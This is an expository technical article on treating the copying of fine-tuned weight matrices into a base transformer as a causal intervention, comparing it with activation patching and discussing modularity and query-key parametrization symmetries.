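# Fine-tuned weight matrices as causal interventions in transformers

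## The weight matrices of a transformer and what fine-tuning changes

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. How it computes these probabilities depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. Small models have under a billion weights and large ones have hundreds of billions, nearly all of them entries of large matrices. Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a *base model*. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, produces a *fine-tuned model* that can, for example, follow instructions or name the actors in a film released after pretraining ended. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the architecture, so the two models have matrices of the same shapes in the same places and differ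 only in the numbers those matrices contain.

A researcher can therefore copy one matrix from the fine-tuned model into the same position in the base model and run the modified model. Several groups have done this to find where in the network a new ability or fact is located. Interpreting the results requires some knowledge of what each matrix does and which others it works with.

### One token through one layer

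*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". This section treats each of the four words as one token. The sizes come from the small open model in *TinyLlama* (2024), which has 22 layers and the same general design as many larger models.

The model first looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table. In TinyLlama, this vector has 2,048 entries. It is the initial value of the *residual stream*, the vector at each token position that every attention and feedforward block reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and, at any depth, equals the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added.

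Each layer consists of an attention block and then a feedforward block. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters the layer. The layer computes

$$x_i' = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_1), \dots, \mathrm{Norm}(x_i)\big)$$

$$x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{FFN}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_i')\big)$$

and passes $x_i''$ to the next layer. (Vectors are rows here, so a matrix multiplies from the right.)

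The Norm step keeps the inputs of a block at a steady scale. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a trained number, the gain:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)} \odot g, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vector and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. A *pre-norm* design normalizes the input of each block and leaves the residual stream itself unchanged. Because of the division, a large addition to the stream at one point shrinks everything else that later blocks read. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that one can multiply the gains into the next matrix without changing the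 model's output, so a matrix and the gains before it act as one matrix.

**Attention.** This is the only place where information moves between positions. An attention block contains several *heads* that work in parallel, 32 of them in TinyLlama. Put $u_i = \mathrm{Norm}(x_i)$. Each head $h$ computes a query, a key and a value at every position:

$$q_i = u_i W_Q^h, \qquad k_i = u_i W_K^h, \qquad v_i = u_i W_V^h$$

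At the word "in", the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position up to and including its own. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\big)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\big(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\big)}$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the head's query and key vectors. If all four scores (after division by $\sqrt{d_h}$) are 0, each word gets a weight of 0.25. If the score for "Colosseum" rises to 2 and the rest stay at 0, its weight climbs to about 0.71 and the other three fall to about 0.10 each. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, and the output projection $W_O$ carries the average back into the residual stream:

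$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \sum_h \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h \, v_j^h\Big) W_O^h$$

Implementations usually concatenate the heads' results and multiply once by a single large $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals the sum above, with each head corresponding to its own block of rows in $W_O$. Queries and keys determine which positions a head draws on, while values and the output projection determine what information it takes from them and how that information enters the residual stream.

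Rotary position embeddings have no trained weights to swap. They rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that word order affects the attention scores. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key projection and one value projection. TinyLlama has 32 query heads but only 4 groups of keys and values, so eight heads share each key projection. This makes "the weights of one head" ambiguous. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count only the head's slices of $W_Q$ and $W_O$ as its own.

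**Feedforward.** The second block works on each position separately. With $w = \mathrm{Norm}(x_i')$,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(w) = \big[\sigma(w W_{\text{gate}}) \odot (w W_{\text{up}})\big] W_{\text{down}}$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth nonlinear function, usually Swish, $\sigma(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. The name for this gated form is SwiGLU. It helps to look at a single entry of the vector in square brackets, a *neuron*, of which TinyLlama has 5,632 per layer. Neuron $n$ takes the dot product of $w$ with column $n$ of the gate matrix and with column $n$ of the up matrix, passes the first through $\sigma$ and multiplies the two. The result, its activation, then scales row $n$ of the down matrix, and the block adds the scaled row to the residual stream. A neuron's weights are thus two columns and one row, in three different matrices. Models without a gate, the kind that Ferrando and colleagues write out,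 have a single input matrix in place of gate and up.

After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies the result by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score per vocabulary token. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities, including the probability of "Rome".

| Matrix | What it reads | What it produces | Size in TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$ (query) | normalized residual stream | queries, compared with keys | 2,048 × 2,048 |
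| $W_K$ (key) | normalized residual stream | keys, compared with queries | 2,048 × 256 |
| $W_V$ (value) | normalized residual stream | vectors that heads average | 2,048 × 256 |
| $W_O$ (output) | heads' averaged values | addition to the residual stream | 2,048 × 2,048 |
| $W_{\text{gate}}$ | normalized residual stream | the factor that passes through $\sigma$ | 2,048 × 5,632 |
| $W_{\text{up}}$ | normalized residual stream | the other factor | 2,048 × 5,632 |
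| $W_{\text{down}}$ | neuron activations | addition to the residual stream | 5,632 × 2,048 |

Only $W_O$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ write to the residual stream, and the other five matrices affect it through these two. The remaining trained weights are the embeddings, the unembedding and the normalization gains. Fine-tuning can change these too, so anyone who combines weights from two models must choose which model to take them from.

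The weight matrices in the equations are the same at every position. For example, the same $W_Q$ of layer 12 computes the query at "The", at "Colosseum" and at every word the model generates. Exchanging it changes all of those queries, unless the experimenter switches weights between positions, as Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) do in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*.

Real models vary this pattern. The Qwen2.5 models, which appear in several exchange experiments, add trained bias vectors to queries, keys and values (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). Qwen3 drops those biases and normalizes queries and keys instead, and its mixture-of-experts versions have 128 alternative feedforward networks, of which 8 run for any given token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Some newer designs depart further, such as Qwen3.5, which replaces standard attention with a different operation, Gated DeltaNet,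 in three of every four layers (*ArchSpace*, 2026).

### Weight differences and hybrid models

Collect all weights of the base model in one long list $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and those of the fine-tuned model in $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. The *weight difference* is

$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

and each component (a matrix, a head, a neuron or a whole block) has its own part of it. On the same input, and with the same random choices during generation, any difference in what the two models do must come from $\Delta$, since nothing else distinguishes them. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, start from this observation. They pair the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a version fine-tuned to reason at length, and measure how far each kind of matrix has moved.

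How far a weight moves during fine-tuning is a poor guide to its importance for the task, because a small change can matter more than a large one. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) looked for a small set of individual weights whose fine-tuned values would be enough for a task. They compared taking the weights that had moved most with searching for the best set by optimization. Optimization did much better, especially when the set was very small.

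Finding out what a part of $\Delta$ does requires running a model that contains it. A *hybrid model* takes some components from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one. Panigrahi and colleagues describe the choice with a mask $\gamma$, a list of zeros and ones:

$$\theta(\gamma) = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{base}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \gamma \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

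A mask of zeros gives the base model, and a mask of ones gives the fine-tuned model. Panigrahi and colleagues give each weight its own entry. Nief and colleagues use one entry per weight matrix, which is more useful for questions about matrices. TinyLlama's 22 layers contain 154 matrices of the seven kinds, so even one entry per matrix allows $2^{154}$ hybrids, about $2 \times 10^{46}$, and experiments can only sample them. The literature calls this operation grafting, weight patching, merging or transplantation, all of which the term *weight replacement* covers.

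Suppose the mask is one on the query matrix of layer 12 and zero everywhere else. Given "The Colosseum is in", layers 1 to 11 compute the same activations as in the base model. The keys and values in layer 12 also stay the same, but the queries change, and so do the attention scores. One head might now give "Colosseum" a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.25. Its output would then be mostly the value vector at "Colosseum", which the base model's $W_V$ computes from the output of the first eleven base layers. Changing the query matrix doesn't affect whether that vector contains anything about Rome. The head's output goes through the base model's $W_O$, and layers 13 to 22 then apply base weights to a residual stream that may be unlike any that either original model would produce.

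Nobody trained this combination of weights, and Shao and Wu at first expected such hybrids to produce meaningless or irrelevant text. Some of theirs did, but others produced coherent mathematics, without which there would be little to interpret.

### Activation patching and the two tests

An older and more common technique, *activation patching*, leaves the weights unchanged and replaces activations, the vectors a model computes as it processes an input. It overwrites a component's output, or the residual stream, in one run with the value recorded in another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the output of one feedforward block, inserts it during a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks how far the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Sun and colleagues use a version for pairs of models, in which the input stays fixed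 and the saved value comes from the fine-tuned model's run on that input.

In causal terms, activation patching fixes a component's output to a value, whereas weight replacement replaces the mechanism that computes the output, so the output still depends on the component's input.

Both techniques require a number $F$ that measures the behaviour, such as accuracy on a set of problems, the probability of a correct name, or, for Sun and colleagues, how closely an internal vector aligns with a direction associated with following an instruction. Let $\gamma_c$ be the mask that is one on component $c$ and zero elsewhere.

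The *sufficiency test* inserts the fine-tuned weights of $c$ into the base model to see whether the new behaviour appears. Its result is $F(\theta(\gamma_c)) - F(\theta_{\text{base}})$. Sun and colleagues divide this by the difference in $F$ between the fine-tuned and base models, so a score of 1 means $c$ alone reproduces the whole difference.

The *necessity test* restores the base weights of $c$ in the fine-tuned model to see whether the new behaviour disappears. Its result is $F(\theta_{\text{ft}}) - F(\theta(1-\gamma_c))$, the drop in $F$ from undoing fine-tuning in $c$ alone.

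Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other in the corresponding tests on activations, and the same is true of weights. If fine-tuning has built two separate routes to the same answer, each using a different matrix, then either matrix may pass the sufficiency test while neither passes the necessity test, because the other route still works.

Calling a matrix "sufficient" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. A query matrix can't predict anything by itself. It passes the test when combined with 153 other matrices from the base model and that model's embeddings and gains, and it might fail with different ones. What does an experimenter learn about a matrix, then, when exchanging it changes the model's behaviour?

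## Replacing a weight matrix as a causal intervention

Causal theory developed around systems that nobody can fully inspect, such as patients in a drug trial or a national economy. By contrast, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers in one obvious sense already know all the low-level causal facts about a neural network, since they have its weights and can measure and change every activation exactly. Researchers therefore don't need causal theory to find out which parts of a transformer are connected, but it helps them state exactly what they change when they replace a matrix. They need that precision because two manipulations that look alike in code can support quite different conclusions.

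### The forward pass as a structural causal model

Geiger and colleagues define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a *mechanism*, a function that computes its value from the values of the other variables. The value usually depends on only a few of them. A variable $Y$ is a direct cause, or *parent*, of $X$ if changing $Y$ alone can change the value that $X$'s mechanism returns. If no variable directly or indirectly causes itself, exactly one assignment of values satisfies all the mechanisms.

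A forward pass fits this definition. Its variables are the activations, from the residual stream at each position and depth to the queries, attention weights, neuron activations and final scores. The input tokens set the starting values. Each layer depends only on earlier layers, and each position only on itself and earlier positions, so there are no cycles. The unique solution is the list of activations that the forward pass computes. In layer 12, the query at position $i$ has the equation $q_i = u_i W_Q$, and its only parent is the normalized residual stream $u_i$. The matrix $W_Q$ *parametrizes* the equation, picking out one function from the family of all linear maps of that shape, and is not itself a variable. Causal theorists call this function, multiplication by $W_Q$, the mechanism of the query. Interpretability researchers often use the word for something more ambitious, such as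 a procedure for getting from a landmark to its city, which a matrix need not be.

An intervention changes mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two variables, a digit $X$ and a truth value $Y$ that is true when $X > 5$. A *hard intervention* replaces a mechanism with a constant. If it makes $Y$ true for every digit, $X$ no longer causes $Y$. A *soft intervention* replaces the mechanism with another function, for example one that makes $Y$ true when $X \le 5$, so $X$ remains a cause. The most general kind, which they call an *interventional*, is a rule that turns the old mechanism into a new one, such as "negate whatever $Y$'s mechanism now returns". Applied once to the original model, this rule has the same result as the soft intervention. Applying the rule again restores the original mechanism, whereas repeating the soft intervention changes nothing further.

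Activation patching is a hard intervention, with the recorded value as the constant. Weight replacement is a soft one, which turns $q_i = u_i W_Q^{\text{base}}$ into $q_i = u_i W_Q^{\text{ft}}$ and leaves $u_i$ as a cause of the query. Geiger and colleagues count hard and soft interventions alike as *mechanism replacement*, but here the term means only the case in which the variable still depends on its causes. (A matrix of zeros is a borderline case. It is a change of weights, but it makes the output zero for every input, so it amounts to a hard intervention.)

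Adding a weight difference to a model is an interventional, and it gives the same result as copying in the fine-tuned weights only if the model is the base model. If someone adds the $\Delta$ of layer 12's query matrix to a third model of the same architecture, the new matrix depends on that model's original matrix, and adding $\Delta$ twice changes it twice. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of change *mechanism transformation*, and evidence about copying a matrix doesn't automatically apply to it.

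In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines draw a similar distinction for probabilistic systems. A *structural* intervention alone determines the distribution of its target and cuts the target off from its other causes. In a drug trial where a coin flip decides who gets the drug, for example, a patient's age no longer influences the treatment. A *parametric* intervention changes how the target depends on its causes without removing that dependence. In their income example, assigning people random incomes would be structural, while adding 10,000 dollars a year to what each person already earns would be parametric, since income would still depend on education and family background. In these terms, activation patching is structural and weight replacement is parametric.

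According to Eberhardt and Scheines, neither kind of intervention is more informative in general. The main advantage of the coin flip is that it removes the influence of unmeasured common causes. This matters less in a network, where the experimenter can read every activation. But when a coin flip sets a variable's value, the experiment provides no evidence about what normally causes that variable. A parametric intervention preserves that evidence.

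### An example with two components

Take a toy model whose residual stream is a single number. Component A adds $a$ times the input to the stream. Component B then adds $b$ times the stream:

$$s = x + ax, \qquad o_B = b\,s, \qquad y = s + o_B = (1+a)(1+b)\,x$$

Here $s$ is the stream after A, $o_B$ is B's output and $y$ is the output of the model. The base model has $a=0$ and $b=1$, and fine-tuning changes these to $a=1$ and $b=2$. With the input $x = 1$, the possibilities are:

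| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Stream after A | B adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Base with B's fine-tuned weight | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Base with B's fine-tuned output | 0 | not used | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Base with A's fine-tuned weight | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Giving the base model B's new weight raises the output from 2 to 3. Patching in B's fine-tuned output raises it to 5. The difference of 2 is A's change passing through B. In the fine-tuned model, B reads a stream of 2, because A has added 1 to it, and B's weight doubles that extra 1. The recorded value of 4 therefore contains a contribution of 2 that began in A:

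$$b_{\text{ft}}\,(s_{\text{ft}} - s_{\text{base}}) = 2 \times (2-1) = 2$$

The weight replacement leaves this contribution out because the new B reads the base model's stream. The patched model still falls 1 short of the fine-tuned model's 6 because a patch on B can't supply what A adds directly to the final output.

The two techniques agree for A. Patching in A's fine-tuned output of 1 and copying A's fine-tuned weight both give a model output of 4, because A reads only the model's input, which is the same in both models. In general, the techniques can disagree on a component only if fine-tuning has changed its inputs by altering earlier components.

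Both 3 and 5 are correct, but they result from different interventions. We get 3 by changing only B's equation, and 5 by setting B's output to its value in the fine-tuned model, whatever caused that value. The 3 is useful for finding where fine-tuning stored a new ability, and the 5 for finding which outputs carry the new information. How much the two results differ in real models has to be measured.

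The two techniques also respond differently to a new input. At $x=3$, the base model with B's new weight computes 3 + 6 = 9 without further help. A patch that held B's output at 4 would give 7, which is of little interest, so experimenters record a fresh value for each input. The fine-tuned B outputs 12 at $x=3$, and the patched model outputs 15. Over all inputs, this procedure has the same effect as replacing B's equation with

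$$o_B = 4x$$

in which B's output depends directly on the input and no longer on the stream. The 4 combines the fine-tuned values of $a$ and $b$. A fresh patch for every input thus brings into the base model the whole fine-tuned computation up to and including B, and no number of inputs will separate B's share of it from A's.

### One matrix, many equations

The toy model has one position, but a real weight matrix is applied at every position of the prompt. On "The Colosseum is in", copying the query matrix of layer 12 changes the equations of four query vectors, or 128 if we count TinyLlama's 32 heads separately. Each further token that the model processes adds 32 to the per-head count.

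This doesn't meet the definitions of Eberhardt and Scheines, which require an intervention to act directly on only one variable. In a footnote, they warn that their results don't hold in general for "fat-hand" interventions, which change two variables in a correlated way. Replacing a whole matrix is always a fat-hand intervention when the variables are individual queries.

One way to restore the condition is to use a coarser variable, the whole list $Q$ of layer-12 queries. Its mechanism is multiplication by $W_Q$ at every position, and exchanging the matrix changes only that mechanism. The formalism allows this, but the conclusion becomes coarser too. If the probability of "Rome" rises after the exchange, the cause may be the new query at "in", which determines what the last position attends to. It may also be the new query at "is", which changes the residual stream there, and a later layer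 then carries the change to "in". The exchange alone can't separate these routes, and if one raises the probability while the other lowers it, the exchange may show no effect. Nief and colleagues switched weights position by position for this reason.

An exchange may also involve several matrices. Geiger and colleagues prove that soft interventions on different variables give the same model in any order, and that a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first. A mask of zeros and ones therefore describes a hybrid model completely, regardless of the order in which the matrices were copied. The theorem doesn't make their effects additive, however. In the toy model, A's weight alone adds 2 and B's alone adds 1, but together they add 4.

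### Effects relative to a pair of models

The toy model also shows what the effect of an exchange depends on. If B's weight goes from $b$ to $b'$ in a model whose A has weight $a$, the output changes by

$$(1+a)(b'-b)\,x$$

The factor $(1+a)$ comes from the model that receives the weight. Changing $b$ from 1 to 2 adds 1 in the base model and 2 in a model that already has the fine-tuned A. If $a$ were −1, A would cancel the stream, so B would multiply zero and the exchange would have no effect.

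The factor $(b'-b)$ is easier to overlook. It depends on both versions of B, because an exchange measures the effect of the *difference* between two versions of a component. If fine-tuning had left $b$ at 1, exchanging B would do nothing, even though B supplies half of the base model's output of 2. Setting $b$ to 0 would reveal B's contribution, since the output would fall to 1. Similarly, if both models rely on a matrix to recall that the Colosseum is in Rome, but fine-tuning didn't change that matrix, exchanging it will have no effect. This doesn't show that the matrix plays no part in the recall.

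A statement such as "the query matrix of layer 12 causes the model to follow instructions" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the two models, the prompts and the measure of behaviour. This need not undermine the causal claim, since a drug trial also compares a treatment with a particular alternative. On the account of causation in *What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward, 2002), a causal relationship must hold under some interventions but not necessarily all. One of its examples is a spring, whose restoring force is proportional to its extension until someone stretches it too far. Similarly, a matrix in a hybrid model will multiply any vector it receives, but a regularity like "this head attends to the landmark" may hold only for residual streams of the kind that occurred in training, and a hybrid can produce streams outside that range. An effect that recurs across many prompts and several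 pairs of models deserves more confidence than one found in a single pair.

### The modularity requirement

All of this assumes that a new weight in B changes only B's equation and leaves the others fixed, a requirement philosophers call *modularity*. If copying B's weight had also altered A, an output of 3 would not be evidence about B in particular.

Woodward counts a system as a mechanism only if how each part works can be changed without changing how the others work. His simplest case is a block sliding down a slope under gravity and friction. Greasing the slope changes how friction depends on the pressure between block and surface, but leaves gravity alone. Moving the apparatus to a weaker gravitational field reduces the pull along the slope and the pressure on it, but friction still depends on pressure in the same way. Because each relationship can change alone, we can work out what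 the block will do after a change in either. If changing how one part works always changes how another works, Woodward takes this as a sign that we have divided the system in the wrong place.

He also describes something close to a biological weight replacement. The bacterium *E. coli* produces certain enzymes only when lactose is present. In the accepted explanation, a regulatory gene makes a protein that blocks the enzyme genes, and lactose leads to the removal of the block. Biologists can replace the regulatory gene with a mutant that makes no working protein. The enzyme genes still work the same way, but without the block the cell produces the enzymes all the time, as the explanation predicts.

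Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, used modularity to defend a central assumption of statistical causal inference. Under the *causal Markov condition*, once one knows a variable's direct causes, only its effects carry any further information about it. Hausman and Woodward argued that anyone who thinks causes can be used to manipulate their effects is implicitly committed to this condition. In *From metaphysics to method* (2006), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that their premise concerns whether a relation that passes a certain test is causal, not whether causes can be used to manipulate effects, and that the proof is also invalid. Hausman and Woodward had already conceded gaps in their first version and rebuilt the argument in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal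 Markov condition* (2006) traces the invalidity partly to their formulating modularity in terms of hard interventions, which break arrows.

Cartwright's objection to modularity is relevant to a deterministic forward pass, although the statistical side of this quarrel has little bearing on one. She argues in *Causation* that many ordinary machines aren't modular, and her main example is a carburettor. The fuel in its chamber depends on the airflow and on what comes out of a tube, the airflow depends on the air pressure, and so on through four laws. The chamber's geometry partly determines the strength of every one of these dependences, so an engineer who wants to change one law has to reshape the chamber, which changes the others. Cartwright regards this as good design, since a separate mechanism for every connection would waste space and material. She thinks that modularity holds for some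 causal systems and fails for others, so it can't be part of what causation is.

Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, replied that an intervention can override an equation without changing its parameters. For example, two falling objects have accelerations $a_1 = g$ and $a_2 = g$. We can't change $g$ for one object alone, but catching the first object makes $a_1 = 0$ and leaves the second falling as before. Similarly, a flow regulator on the carburettor's tube could set the fuel flow without changing the chamber.

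Pearl's reply works for hard interventions, but replacing a weight matrix isn't one. The queries at "Colosseum" and "in" share $W_Q$, just as the two falling objects share $g$. Activation patching can set one query without changing the other, like the hand that catches one object. Replacing $W_Q$ changes how both queries are computed, just as changing $g$ would change how both objects fall.

### Independent weights and independent functions

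A transformer differs from the carburettor at the level of whole matrices, because each matrix is stored separately and overwriting one leaves the others unchanged. In the earlier paper *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) described one sense of modularity in which there could be a second system with all the same laws except the law for one effect. She saw no reason to assume that such a system must always be possible. For transformers, a hybrid model is such a system, and anyone can build one.

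The exceptions arise when several heads share weights. In TinyLlama, for example, an edit to the key projection meant for one head also changes the keys of seven others. Unlike with a carburettor, the experimenter can separate these effects by making a second copy of the projection in software and assigning it to that head alone.

Compensation doesn't violate modularity, though it can look like another exception. Boone's *Robustness and Modularity* discusses the apparent conflict between modularity and robustness, a system's ability to maintain a function when something disturbs one of the structures that support it. Suppose an experimenter restores the base weights of one matrix in a fine-tuned model, and a later head makes up for the loss. The head's output changes because its input has changed, but it still computes the same function of that input. The matrix therefore fails the necessity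 test even though the model is as modular as before.

Modularity therefore holds for the weights by construction, but this doesn't show that each matrix has its own function. Woodward presents independent changeability as one of several necessary conditions for a good account of a mechanism, and it is very easy to meet in a computer. An experimenter can overwrite every seventh entry of $W_Q$ and leave the rest of the model alone, yet nobody would expect that set of entries to have a function. In *E. coli*, biologists had to find out by experiment that the regulatory gene can change by itself, so the finding supported their explanation. In a transformer, the weights can be changed independently because of how programmers store them, and this would be true even if the weights were random.

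In Cartwright's example of a toaster, a lever moves the rack, and a bolt joins the two. She argues that the bolt is one of the facts that make the toaster's laws what they are, rather than one more cause at work inside the running toaster. A weight matrix has the same position in the causal model of a forward pass. (One can also draw $W_Q$ as a variable with an arrow to every query. Copying in a new matrix is then a hard intervention on $W_Q$, but still a soft one on the queries.) Activation patching interferes with one machine while it runs, whereas weight replacement compares two machines that differ in a bolt. This comparison can show that the bolt makes a difference without showing that it has a task separate from the lever's.

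Training makes separate tasks less likely because it adjusts all the matrices together. A fine-tuned query matrix was trained alongside fine-tuned keys, but in a hybrid it may be paired with base keys. Since attention scores depend only on the match between queries and keys, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can even change together in ways that leave every score the same. Unlike the laws of a carburettor, which its designer ties to one another, a transformer's equations can be changed one at a time. But training fits their weights to one another, so changing one equation may leave the rest working badly.

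Whether a matrix has a function of its own is really a question about a simpler description of the network. Geiger and colleagues give a criterion for when such a description is accurate. Let $M$ be the network and $M^*$ the simpler description. A map $\tau$ translates activations into values of the description's variables, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the description. The two models match exactly if, for every intervention $I$ in the chosen set,

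$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(M^*_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

If we change the network, run it and translate the result into the terms of the description, we must get the same answer as when we make the corresponding change in the description and work out what follows. The interventions in the set may be soft, so the criterion applies to weight replacement as well as to patching.

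A faulty description of B can pass the sufficiency test on B and fail only when the experimenter varies something else. With $x=1$, the base model outputs 2 and the hybrid with B's new weight outputs 3. The description "B adds 1 to the stream before fine-tuning and 2 after" fits both outputs. If A's weight is replaced as well, the stream before B is 2, so this description predicts an output of 4, but the network outputs 6. The description "B adds $b$ times whatever is in the stream" gets every case right.

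Claims about real matrices are often faulty because they attribute a fixed contribution to the matrix. Suppose someone claims that the query matrix of layer 12 picks out the landmark in a prompt, and supports this with one hybrid in which the probability of "Rome" rises. The claim also implies that the matrix still picks out the landmark when the surrounding weights come from the other model, including the key matrix that produces the keys its queries have to match.

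## Which matrices have an effect separable from their partners

Queries affect a transformer's output only through their dot products with keys, so any claim about the effect of a query matrix is partly a claim about the key matrix it is paired with. Value and output matrices depend on each other in the same way, as do some of the weights of a feedforward neuron. An experimenter can use the algebra to work out how much of the effect of swapping one matrix could come from this dependence, and which matrices to swap together to avoid it.

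### Products inside an attention head

Leave rotary embeddings aside for now. Substituting the definitions of query and key into a head's score gives

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{u_i \,\big(W_Q W_K^\top\big)\, u_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The two matrices appear only as the product $W_Q W_K^\top$. The head adds the vector $\sum_j a_{ij}\, u_j W_V W_O$ at position $i$, so the value and output matrices also appear only as a product. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe a head by these two products, without separate queries, keys and values. Models store the factors because using them takes much less computation. For one head of TinyLlama, $W_Q W_K^\top$ would have about 4.2 million entries, while its two factors together have about 262,000.

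Now suppose fine-tuning changes the query matrix by $\Delta_Q$ and the key matrix by $\Delta_K$. The new product has four terms:

$$(W_Q+\Delta_Q)(W_K+\Delta_K)^\top = W_QW_K^\top + \Delta_Q W_K^\top + W_Q\Delta_K^\top + \Delta_Q\Delta_K^\top$$

Inserting the fine-tuned query matrix into the base model adds $\Delta_Q W_K^\top$, and inserting the fine-tuned key matrix adds $W_Q\Delta_K^\top$. The *cross term* $\Delta_Q\Delta_K^\top$ appears only in a model with both changes. The necessity test on the query matrix removes both $\Delta_Q W_K^\top$ and the cross term. If the head's input stays fixed, the sufficiency and necessity tests on a query matrix therefore change the scores by amounts that differ by exactly the cross term's contribution.

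If fine-tuning changes each matrix by about 1%, the cross term will usually be about a hundredth of the size of the other two changes, but it can also account for the whole effect. Suppose that in the base model, the same one of the 64 entries is always zero in a head's query and key vectors. Fine-tuning changes the query matrix so that the query at "in" has a 2 in this entry, and the key matrix so that the key at "Colosseum" has a 1 there. Ignoring the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the score for "Colosseum" rises from 0 to 2, and its attention weight from 0.25 to 0.71. If we insert only one of the new matrices, the 2 or the 1 is multiplied by zero, and the score stays at 0. Both matrices therefore fail the sufficiency test but pass the necessity test. The same can happen with value and output matrices, when a new value matrix puts information into an entry that the old output matrix multiplies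 by zero.

A change in the product can also have no effect. Adding the same constant to all of a query's scores does not change the softmax output, which *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) lists as one of the exact symmetries of attention. In a model without rotary embeddings, a bias vector on the keys adds such a constant, so exchanging it has no effect. Qwen2.5 has both a key bias and rotary embeddings, which make the bias's contribution vary with the distance between query and key, so exchanging the bias can have an effect there.

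### Different weights for the same function

A product doesn't determine its factors. Take a head whose query and key matrices are single numbers. In a *balanced* model, both are 1. In an *unbalanced* model, the query weight is 2 and the key weight is 0.5. Everything else is the same. Since both products are 1, the two models give the same output for every input. Suppose that a product of 1 gives "Colosseum" a score of 2 and the other three words scores of 0:

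| Model | Query weight | Key weight | Product | Attention to "Colosseum" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Unbalanced | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Balanced, with the unbalanced query weight | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Balanced, with the unbalanced key weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

Swapping the query weight doubles every score, even though the two models behave identically, because the new query weight and the old key weight are on different scales. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the query weight stores a difference in behaviour. The effect of exchanging a single matrix can therefore depend on a model's *parametrization*, the way it represents its function, as well as on the function itself.

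Real heads have much more of this freedom. If queries and keys have 64 entries, any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $G$ gives an equivalent pair, because

$$(W_Q G)\big(W_K (G^{-1})^\top\big)^\top = W_Q\, G\, G^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

Similarly, $W_V G$ and $G^{-1} W_O$ have the same product as $W_V$ and $W_O$. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that two attention blocks of this kind compute the same function only if they differ by nothing more than these changes and the order of their heads. The theorem excludes some cases, such as two heads with identical query-key products.

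If we apply the same $G$ to both models, every swap gives the same result as before, because the $G$ in one model's queries still cancels the $G^{-1}$ in the other model's keys. A single-matrix swap is misleading only when the two models use different coordinates for a head's queries and keys.

### Limits from rotary embeddings and shared keys

Rotary embeddings put a rotation $R_{i-j}$, which depends on the distance between the two positions, in the middle of the score:

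$$u_i\, W_Q\, R_{i-j}\, W_K^\top u_j^\top$$

The four terms of the expansion remain, each with the rotation in the middle, but $G$ now cancels only if it commutes with every such rotation. The rotations turn the entries in pairs, each pair in its own plane. Tran and colleagues prove that $G$ can then only turn and stretch each plane separately. For a head with 64-entry queries, this reduces the free numbers in $G$ from 4,096 to 64. Multiplying all the queries by 2 and all the keys by 0.5 is still allowed, so the example above also applies to rotary models.

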